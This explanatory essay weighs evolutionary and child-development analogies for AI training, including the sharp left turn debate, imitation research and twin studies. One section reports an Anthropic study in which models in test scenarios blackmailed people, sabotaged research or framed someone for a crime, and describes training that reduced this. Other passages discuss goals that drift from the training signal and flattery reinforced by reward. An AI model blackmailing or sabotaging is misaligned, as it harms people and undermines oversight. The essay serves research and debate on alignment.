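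In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added a claim about timing, which Soares called the "sharp left turn". *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes both at length. Soares expects that some AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, much as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects the good behaviour that its developers instilled to fail at the same time. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that reality "hits back" against false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal that produced the right behaviour in training and leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

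Yudkowsky and Soares make their case most fully in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online companion, they give the example of squirrels. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, so the instinct spread. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, but it would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could do that. Human taste has a similar history. Evolution could more easily connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than build in a concept of nutrition, and this shortcut worked until people invented junk food.

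Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also picks up whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They expect that a very capable AI trained this way would want things that seem pointless to us, with human extinction as a side effect. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares such preferences to the peacock's tail, which would also have been hard to foresee.

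These writings use human evolution to argue both that a system's goals can differ from its training signal and that its abilities will suddenly outpace those goals. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Whether selection ever had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objected in 2023 that fitness is only a measure of selection and was never its target. Suppose a light-coloured moth has 300 offspring, of which 1% survive, so that its fitness is 3. In a sooty city, dark moths are harder for birds to see. If 1.33% of their offspring survive, their fitness is 4. When both kinds start out equally common, the share of dark moths after seven generations is:

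4⁷ ÷ (4⁷ + 3⁷) ≈ 88%

The fitness figures describe how strongly predation by birds favours dark moths. Sotala says that selection is for darkness while the air is polluted and for lightness once it is clean again. In some bacteria, selection runs in a cycle. Making a toxin and its antidote is an advantage while rivals are vulnerable. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote, until the toxin becomes useful again. In Sotala's view, evolved minds therefore had no constant target to miss, and a developer who rewards the same thing throughout training should get a system whose goals match the reward more closely.

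One reply to Sotala is that dark and light moths each spread because they survived better, so survival and reproduction stayed constant as the standard. The behaviour that earns reward also changes in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself, and a trick that beats weak opponents stops earning reward once they learn to counter it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection favours the bacterial toxin at one time and works against it at another. But bacteria can leave more descendants by dropping a useless toxin, just as AlphaGo can win by dropping a trick that no longer works. The reply to Sotala seems right, and evolution doesn't differ from reinforcement learning in the way his argument requires.

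No ancestral brain had a concept of inclusive fitness, which biologists only defined in 1964, so selection couldn't attach a desire to it. A language model, by contrast, learns the concepts of honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before its first reward. Post-training therefore has no close counterpart to a squirrel's problem of having to act before it could understand.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on this order of events. Rewards from human raters fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people call you helpful" about equally well, and a model that understands both could learn either. This is a good argument, but it is about the inductive bias of networks, and the squirrel example adds little to it.

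### How far people have strayed

Sotala also thinks the contraception example exaggerates how much people have changed. Children need years of care to survive, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. Long before modern contraception, people limited their families by neglect or infanticide. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, one study recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, have fewer children than farmers, who see them as future workers. Most people today still want children, and in a 2022 survey only 22% neither had nor wanted any. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that trained goals are robust, since people have kept caring for their offspring even as human abilities have grown enormously.

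Humans have also done very well by the standard of fitness. A commenter on an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that there are about 8 billion people and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks human goals have been a disaster for human genes. But it is weak evidence about what people want, because humans could have reached the same numbers by caring about fitness or by caring about food, sex and their children.

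Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, replies that small mismatches grow when a system pursues its goals harder and with more options. For example, parents would probably go on loving children who somehow no longer had genomes. Parental love is already separate from genetic fitness, although most parents have not yet had to choose between them.

Old drives can also lead to new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about others, but nobody could eradicate a disease until there were vaccines and international organisations to distribute them. Someone who had watched humans for the 100,000 years before the smallpox campaign would have seen nothing like it. So even if a model's goals stay the same as it becomes more capable, its past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do.

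Sotala has since accepted that behaviour can persist after it stops serving the purpose it evolved for, and that the same could happen in AI. He rejects the stronger claim that evolution gives us reason to expect a trained system to stray so far that its original goal is unrecognisable. His position is sensible, because human history contains clear examples of a mismatch but gives us no way to calculate how large the mismatch will be in a network.

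### Where the gap opens

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each person's brain learns afresh, from the rewards and experiences of one lifetime. Comparing ancient and modern people therefore means comparing two training runs on different data, rather than observing one brain that was trained in the ancestral environment and then used in the modern one. Developers, however, usually worry that a single model will behave well in training and badly afterwards.

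Pope is right about this, but the gap between fitness and human goals remains, and his point helps locate it. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and many of its first users had grown up without it. Throughout their lives, their brains had received rewards for sweetness, warmth, sex and company, but never for fitness itself. Selection had shaped their reward system this way because pursuing those things usually led to fitness.

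Two separate mismatches are possible here:

| | In people | In models |
|---|---|---|
| Between the purpose and the reward | Selection favoured fitness, but the brain rewards sweetness and sex | Developers want helpfulness, but a grader rewards answers that look helpful |
| Between the reward and the goal | Some people know heroin would be rewarding and don't want it | A model may come to want something that merely accompanied its reward |

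Contraception is mainly an example of a mismatch between purpose and reward. So is flattery in chatbots, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. They say that training often reinforced flattery, so when a model flatters its users, the fault lies with the training signal. Developers can notice a badly chosen reward and replace it, whereas natural selection could not.

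*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training to animal breeding. A breeder decides which trait to favour, looks at the results and chooses again, which is closer to what AI developers do than natural selection is. But breeders can also get behaviour they didn't intend. Border collies were bred to herd sheep, and the same drive leads them to chase cars and try to round up children.

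Yudkowsky and Soares describe some important differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's companion. Selection had to work through a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They think the small genome helped make people honest, because it had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, and it was simpler to build people who care about honesty. A large network could store such a guide. The simulated cheetahs of Shuvaev and colleagues fit this idea loosely, since those built from a small genome used ordinary gaits while the others often tumbled or slid.

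However, this difference also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's own example. They explain the squirrel's instinct and the human sweet tooth by what was easy for genes to build. If networks lack the limits that made human honesty likely, they may also lack some of the limits that made human cravings crude. Yudkowsky and Soares do advise using biological analogies narrowly and with care.

### Pope's arithmetic of culture

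Pope's main target is the sharp left turn. In most species, he argues, whatever an animal learns in its life disappears when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans found a way around this by passing on part of what they learn through culture. To show how much difference that made, he assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

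2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

He counts one generation of natural selection as a single update. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still advances faster than genes by a factor of:

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Pope rounds this to 100,000. Both the number of updates and the share that survives are guesses, and he assumes that an update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. But the conclusion would hold even with large errors. If culture preserved only one part in a million, it would still be over 1,200 times as fast as selection.

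On this account, human brains had always done an enormous amount of learning, and culture stopped nearly all of it from going to waste, so brains didn't need to suddenly become much better at learning. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because gradient descent accumulates what it learns in one set of weights. Researchers have tried training methods with two loops, but the imbalance in computation between the loops was small. In MAML, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

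Pope says that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to do three things:

- create an inner learner whose own objective has nothing to do with human values
- give it billions of times as much optimising power as the outer process
- let it run without supervision

He thinks AI developers can learn little from evolution, and illustrates this with an imaginary carmaker called EVO-Inc. Its cars sometimes explode, and other carmakers worry that theirs will too. Then they discover that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and use armed landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can avoid the problem by not using landmines. The crash data would not help them, and might even lead them to waste money on armour between the driver and the wheels.

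Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own new training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, because developers can experiment with current systems.

### What counts as evidence

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) disagrees with Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened should be at least somewhat worrying. On EVO-Inc., he replies that if a leading carmaker really did fit landmines to its cars, that would be worth knowing for anyone who trusts companies to avoid obvious dangers. He also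 considers the figure of "billions" arbitrary, because an inner learner only needs to be better than the outer process at whatever matters.

Pope answered that the human jump is evidence of a general tendency only if it would have been less likely without one. Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that inner learners generally break away from the process that made them, and that such a tendency would certainly have produced the human jump. The jump should then change their mind by an amount that depends on how likely it was anyway:

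| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

Mowshowitz is right in principle that the jump is some evidence, because it would be no evidence only if it was certain to happen anyway. But if Pope's explanation is nearly certain, the jump is very weak evidence. Their disagreement therefore depends on how well anyone understands the history of culture.

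### The missing part of the history

Kulveit thinks nobody understands the rise of human culture well enough. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he points out that animals had ways to pass on information without genes before humans existed. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers inherit dams. If this were an easy way to gain a huge advantage, it would be odd for evolution to have left that advantage unused until humans.

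Pope's own arithmetic makes this problem worse, because it implies that if chimpanzees pass on even a millionth of what they learn, their culture should improve about a thousand times faster than their genes. Young chimpanzees in West Africa do learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their mothers. Yet their tools have hardly changed in thousands of years, so having some way to pass on knowledge is evidently not enough for fast cultural progress.

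A comment on Kulveit's essay suggests that language made the difference, because only symbols can pass on more general knowledge than is lost when people die. Kulveit replies that language is the kind of invention that can cause a sudden change. He imagines that repeating a certain 128-bit string lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to pass the string on, but the jump would have come only when someone found it by chance. He also suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread between brains and led to discoveries such as the use of fire. If something like this happened, a similar surprise in AI is harder to rule out.

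More specifically, Byrnes thinks Pope's account leaves out what he calls autonomous learning. Science needs people to produce and pass on ideas, but they also have to select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense and they get better at telling. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the moment when AI systems become able to learn this way without limit.

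Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree, and that AI hadn't proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. He warned that his assessment might soon be out of date, and AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematics is easier than most fields because a computer can check a finished proof. Military strategy and moral philosophy have no such checker, so a system would have to judge for itself which ideas to keep.

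Current models also lose some of what they learn, a kind of waste that Pope says AI training avoids. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the lesson is gone, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. An AI that kept and shared such lessons could improve quickly, in a way that resembles the start of human culture. The effect could still be far smaller than it was for humans, since the weights already hold most of what a model knows.

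### What the two conclusions require

| Premise | Does "goals can differ from the training signal" need it? | Does "abilities will suddenly outrun goals" need it? | How well it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals can produce the same behaviour in training | Yes | Yes | Well |
| New conditions can separate those goals | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Abilities grow faster than developers can correct the system | No | Yes | Possible, but human history is weak evidence for it |
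| New abilities spread to new areas and good behaviour doesn't | No | Yes | Unsettled |

The claim that goals can differ from a training signal doesn't depend on culture, billions of inner steps or even evolution. The robot that learned to seek red objects because the bin was red illustrates it just as well. People are a useful example because they show that a capable, intelligent system can understand what it was selected for and not care. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character defends the comparison by arguing that evolution is our only example of an outer loop that produced general intelligence, though a single example can't show how often an outcome happens, only that it is possible.

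The forecast of a sharp left turn depends much more on the claim that good behaviour won't keep up with new abilities. Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals gives some reason to expect this. A model that misunderstands chemistry will get bad results whether or not anyone is watching, while a model with a slightly wrong goal may get excellent results by its own standards. During training, though, developers test models, find bad behaviour and train against it, which natural selection never did in the middle of a human life.

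Pope adds evidence from AI itself. He lists eight methods for making models behave well, such as training on human preferences, and eleven recent improvements in ability or efficiency. He expects no serious conflict between any of the methods and any of the improvements, even though the researchers behind the improvements weren't trying to avoid one. Mowshowitz objects that the evidence comes from systems of broadly similar ability, and that the worry has always been about much more capable ones. Byrnes makes a similar complaint in a discussion of his review, saying that a commenter is in effect inferring from the lack of a sharp left turn so far that there will never be one. The dispute depends on whether methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, which researchers can measure, and more facts about early humans won't settle it.

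### A designer instead of evolution

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training, but he draws a similar warning from how people learn within a lifetime. He imagines a designer called Ev who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted to create humans with high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards. Injury hurts, so that they will avoid it, and sugar tastes good when they are hungry. She tests the design on the African savannah, adjusts it and then leaves the humans alone.

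Ev stands for AI developers, and a human lifetime again stands for training. She chose every reward for a sensible reason, but people still behave in ways that surprise her. They refuse to walk under ladders. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. She made them curious so that they would explore their surroundings, but they stay indoors and explore video games instead.

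This is a better comparison than the original because it relies on something that people and some AI systems share, which is that they learn from rewards somebody or something else chose. It also avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs, since each person learns directly from Ev's rewards. Ev's humans never stop learning from their rewards, so they resemble the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, one that keeps learning and inventing on its own, more closely than they resemble today's language models.

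The story also depends on Ev staying away for 100,000 years. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* argues that her absence is the real source of danger, and that the degree of supervision matters more than whether learning is lost between generations. If Ev had visited every decade, she could have noticed the first sweet shops and adjusted the reward for sugar. AI developers can check far more often, but checking only helps if they can recognise a problem. If a system works in fields they don't understand, or much faster than they can follow, they could watch it constantly and still learn little more than Ev did.

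## Teaching, imitation and upbringing

Parents supervise their children far more closely than Ev supervised her humans. They also demonstrate skills and explain what is right and wrong. A language model also learns from people's written examples and explanations. Whether its training resembles an upbringing depends partly on how much children learn by copying.

### Whether children imitate

In September 2025, Patel and Richard Sutton disagreed about whether children start by imitating. Patel said they do. They try to make the sounds their mothers make, repeat words they don't understand, and later copy how their elders hunt. Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of which movements to make. He thinks no animal ever gets a list of correct actions. When Patel mentioned school, Sutton called it an exception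 and pointed out that squirrels manage without it.

For the first months of life, Sutton is mostly right. In a 2012 study by Karen Adolph and colleagues, toddlers learning to walk averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, and nobody can show a toddler which muscles to tense. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first nine weeks, using eleven gestures, and found no evidence of copying, although psychologists had long believed that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue.

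Learning to speak combines imitation with trial and error. In 2008, Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade asked some mothers to respond immediately when their nine-month-olds babbled, and others to respond at moments unrelated to the babbling. Infants who got immediate responses began to use the sound patterns in their mothers' speech, while the others did not. The mothers' speech gave the infants sounds to imitate, but the infants still had to find the mouth movements that would produce them.

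A language model doesn't have to do this, because what it reads and what it produces are both tokens. Pretraining therefore supplies the list of correct actions that Sutton says animals never get. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation is reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded for how well it predicted the true one. This understates the difference, because pretraining supplies the right token every time. An untrained K2-Horizon model that learned only whether its guess was right would have to find that token by luck, about once in 250,000 tries. Patel accepts that the match is loose and compares it to the one between planes and birds.

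### Copying steps that do nothing

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that children imitate. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a tool into the hole underneath, which achieved nothing. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. Some boxes were opaque, while others were clear, so that a barrier could be seen stopping the tool from reaching the reward through the top hole.

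Twelve young chimpanzees copied the useless steps when the box was opaque but tended to leave them out when it was clear. Children aged three and four copied the steps with both boxes. The chimpanzees' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that animals have no basic learning process of imitation, because the chimpanzees did copy when they couldn't see how the box worked.

Psychologists call the children's behaviour over-imitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have since found it in several cultures and in adults, but not in other primates. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that over-imitation increased between ages five and eight, even with familiar objects. If it were a simple failure to understand the task, it should become rarer with age.

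A wish to please the experimenter can't fully explain why people copy useless steps. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a test on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Of the 100 who had watched someone else open the box, 84 performed at least some of the useless steps, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not watched anyone.

It is less clear why people do this. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that most experiments use a puzzle box and an unfamiliar adult. Many experiments also score a child who taps the box once the same as one who taps it five times, although the exact number can matter a great deal in a ritual.

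The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2016 book *The Secret of Our Success* that many useful skills are too complicated for anyone to work out alone. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Boiling it removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who eat it for years can still be slowly poisoned. Women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, then leave it for days before baking it. A cook who skipped steps would notice no harm for years, so she would wrongly conclude from trial and error that they were unnecessary. Copying every step would protect her even if she didn't know why it worked.

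When Patel described Henrich's view with the example of seal hunting, Sutton accepted it but called learning from others "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". This kind of learning matters more for the comparison with language models, because their training text mostly records what people have passed on to each other, though Sutton's description may be fair for how an infant's brain works.

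### What a model takes from culture

A girl learning to prepare manioc can watch, try it herself and have her mother correct her, whereas a model in pretraining gets only what somebody wrote down. Writing can convey a lot of practical knowledge, as Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. Successive generations of people played video games, and each passed on advice, in words, about how the game worked, what to aim for and what to avoid. Later generations got further.

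Children are also more selective than a network in pretraining. When they want to learn a skill, they tend to copy what the other person meant to do and leave out apparent mistakes, according to *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). A network lowers its loss by predicting whatever comes next, including mistakes.

Yiu and colleagues, who include the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, argue that language models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries. These pass on what people have already discovered, whereas a child can also discover new things by acting on the world. To test this, they asked how someone might draw a circle without a compass. The options were a stove, a teapot with a round base, and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. They also asked which object goes best with a compass.

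| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) | 60% | 9% |

The models did worse on the second question, as Yiu and colleagues had predicted. But GPT-4's score was already within ten percentage points of the children's, while the oldest OpenAI model almost always failed.

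The other main test uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. Four-year-olds experimented with it and worked out how it operated. The language models of the time couldn't work this out, even when Yiu and colleagues gave them descriptions of what the children had done and seen.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know. They wrote that large models, like library catalogues, are not intelligent agents. In May 2026, *AI as Social Technology* repeated that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

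### Models that explore

Newer models are much better at finding out how something works. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the blicket experiment under a new name in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, with Gopnik again among the researchers. Four objects could go on the machine, which lit up either when any special object was present or only when all of them were. This left 32 possible explanations.

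Under the harder "all" rule, 34 of 51 adults who ran their own tests found both the objects and the rule. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did so in 22 of 24 attempts, and the other five models did so in 1 to 15. When they succeeded, GPT-5 needed 10 tests on average and the adults needed 11. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below the top humans, but they define top humans as participants who got everything right, so any model that makes a mistake ranks below them.

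The experiment also found that adults learned less when they saw only the results of someone else's tests. Adults who ran their own tests under the "all" rule identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who watched the same tests. The figure was 12% for adults who proposed tests but then saw the outcomes of someone else's. During pretraining, a model can only read about experiments that other people chose, but it can choose its own once it is able to act.

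By late 2026, models were exploring very well in at least one kind of setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists scores in its *Results* table of 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and nearly 100% for GPT-6 in September. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person. The model did this with OpenAI's own memory system, which kept its earlier reasoning available. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 63%.

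The broader comparison of models to a library catalogue no longer fits, because a catalogue can't investigate an unfamiliar game. The narrower claim that predicting text and images isn't enough for discovery could still be true, since current models also learn from reward.

Gopnik's group also stresses that children choose what to explore. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers have already chosen the goal, and players have to find it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let 175 people and five models choose which of six potions to learn to brew. The researchers didn't pay people for learning recipes or tell them there would be a test at the end, yet people gradually explored, and did so in different ways. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and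 separate runs of the same model varied little.

Repeating a recipe that works is reasonable when a game doesn't require anything more. Most of these models also date from 2025, although the later GPT-5.4 gave the same general result. So models can now explore well to reach a goal, but there is less evidence that they explore out of anything like curiosity.

### Examples, principles and reasons

Developers can teach a model how to behave by giving it examples of good behaviour, a written statement of principles, or the reasons behind the behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues compared these approaches at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested models in fictional scenarios where the model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did such things in 22% of trials.

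The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples, instructing the AI that wrote them to, for instance, care about honesty or leave important decisions to humans. The new answers still ended in the right action, but they also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on them, with the instructions deleted, lowered the rate to about 3%.

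In the most efficient training data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could get what they wanted by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight and asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, the same reduction as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

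Claude produced these answers by writing a draft and then revising it with the relevant part of its constitution for reference. Without the revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so discussing dilemmas alone did little good.

The researchers taught principles separately, by training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The documents and stories didn't describe the test scenarios, but together they lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reward-based training.

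These effects are large, but the experiments don't fully isolate the role of reasons. An instruction to care about honesty could change an answer's tone and choice of options as well as its explanation. A stricter test would keep the actions the same and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty grader.

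### Parents who explain rules

In 1967, the developmental psychologists Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied a similar question in families. They compared parents who relied on force or threats with parents who pointed out how misbehaviour affected other people, which they called induction. In middle-class families, 12-year-olds tended to show more guilt after doing wrong and more consideration for others if their mothers used induction, and less of both if their mothers relied on force. They found few such links in working-class families.

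Hoffman's explanation was that induction draws a child's attention to the other person's distress, so the child feels empathy and guilt. Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found results consistent with this in 1996. Children whose parents used more induction were more empathetic, and the more empathetic children were more helpful.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because parents also respond to their children. A calm child is easier to reason with than one having a tantrum. In 1986, Kathleen Anderson and colleagues observed mothers with their own sons and with other mothers' sons. All the mothers, including those whose own sons were well behaved, gave more commands and reacted more negatively to boys with serious behaviour problems.

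Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets an explanation. In a 1969 experiment by Ross Parke, young boys heard a loud buzzer when they reached for certain toys. Boys who were also told why they shouldn't touch the toys touched them less when left alone. But the experiment measured a few minutes of behavior with some toys rather than a child's character. Researchers have better causal evidence that explanations help in training models than in bringing up children, because they can train copies of one model in different ways.

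Explanations probably work for different reasons in children and models, even if the effects are similar. In Hoffman's account, an explanation works because the child already cares when someone else is hurt. For a model, an explanation is more text to learn from, and it changes the weights whether or not the model has anything like that concern.

### What twin studies measure

Parents who explain things also pass on their genes, which could influence a child's temperament directly. Researchers try to separate the two influences by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.60 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.40. If both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same degree, the differences between people divide up as follows:

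Genes: 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 40%

Shared upbringing: 0.60 − 0.40 = 20%

Everything else: 1 − 0.60 = 40%

In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits. On average, genes accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in a trait and shared upbringing for 17%. The remaining third covers experiences that siblings don't share, chance and measurement error. For antisocial behaviour, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman estimated in 2002 that shared upbringing accounted for 16% of the variation.

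The figures describe why people in the studied families differ, and they would change if the families changed. They don't show that upbringing hardly matters, or that training can't do much for a model's character. In a village where every family speaks Portuguese, upbringing explains none of the differences in which language people speak, but every child there learned Portuguese from other people.

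Upbringing can also raise or lower the average without showing up in such figures. In a 2015 study, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues compared pairs of Swedish brothers in which one grew up with their biological parents and the other with an adoptive family, usually a better educated one. The adopted brothers scored about four points higher on intelligence tests.

Models don't have relatives of two known degrees of relatedness, so the calculation can't be done for them. Developers can also vary training far more than families vary in how they raise children. The 17% figure for people therefore doesn't limit how much training can change a model, and the large effects that Kutasov and colleagues found don't show that parents have more influence than twin studies suggest.

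### Bringing up an AI like a child

The "model raising" proposal, which would teach values from the first token, takes the comparison with upbringing literally. Patel put a milder version to Sutton. He said good parents try to give their children decent values in case they end up with power, even though they don't plan for their son to become president. He thought developers could aim for an AI that is honest and refuses to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop anyone from teaching children honesty. Sutton warned that children will still come up with values their parents find strange.

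Steven Byrnes raises the more basic objection that a loving family isn't enough without the right innate drives. Children care about approval and company before anyone teaches them to, and Byrnes attributes such drives to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which a language model lacks. In the 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months and tried to treat them alike. Gua never learned to speak, but the boy began to copy her food calls.

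Children also differ in how they respond to similar parenting. In 1997, Jane Wootton and colleagues found that poor parenting was associated with bad behaviour in most children, but not in those who showed little guilt or empathy. Later studies haven't always found such a clear difference, but the result fits the idea that parents depend on emotions in the child that they didn't create.

The objection is weaker for a language model during training than for a child. A developer doesn't need the model to want approval, since a grade works without that desire. The lack of drives matters more when the model meets a situation that its training didn't cover. A child who has never heard of blackmail may still feel bad on seeing the victim cry and can learn from that feeling, whereas a deployed model can draw only on its training and its context.

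One reply is that pretraining supplies some of what is missing, since human writing is full of guilt, sympathy and shame. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. They think Claude Sonnet 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AIs in fiction, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In one scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. If that explanation is right, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining when its moral training doesn't cover a situation, somewhat as a child relies on instinct.

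The text a model learns from is much more mixed than a child's instincts, because it also includes blackmailers and murderous computers. Developers can try to improve the mixture. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories in which an AI handled criticism calmly and set healthy boundaries. Misbehaviour fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, although many of the stories described only ordinary difficult conversations. They don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had learned to describe a good character more completely than they had adopted it.

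## How people and models carry lessons to new situations

Ilya Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem with models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He told Patel that models need more data than people do and are also less robust, making mistakes that even a 15-year-old wouldn't make. In his story of the two students, he also assumes that a talented person carries a skill from programming contests into a whole career.

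Since 1901, psychologists have measured how well people carry skills and habits into new settings. People do worse at this than Sutskever's remark suggests.

### What practice does for other skills

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles, between 10 and 100 square centimetres, until they were much more accurate. They then tested the same people on other pieces of paper. The improvement was 44% as large for different shapes of the same size as for the practised rectangles, and 30% as large for larger rectangles. Oddly, it was 52% as large when both shape and size changed, which shows how noisy results from a handful of people are. Even so, much of the benefit disappeared, although people were still judging the area of paper by eye. Thorndike concluded that practice helps with a new task only as far as the two tasks share specific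 elements.

Psychologists call the effect of training on a closely related task near transfer, and its effect on a very different task far transfer. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons and found that children who took them gained about a third of a standard deviation on school and cognitive tests. But hardly any of the studies had given the comparison group another new activity, so the novelty of the lessons and the attention that came with them could have produced the gain. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined the meta-analyses on memory training, video games, music and chess. They found that memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, but that the average far-transfer effect was zero after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished results.

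These programmes are mostly short and narrow, and years of schooling do better. In a 2018 analysis of data on more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. So in people, broad training can carry over where drilling like that of Sutskever's student doesn't.

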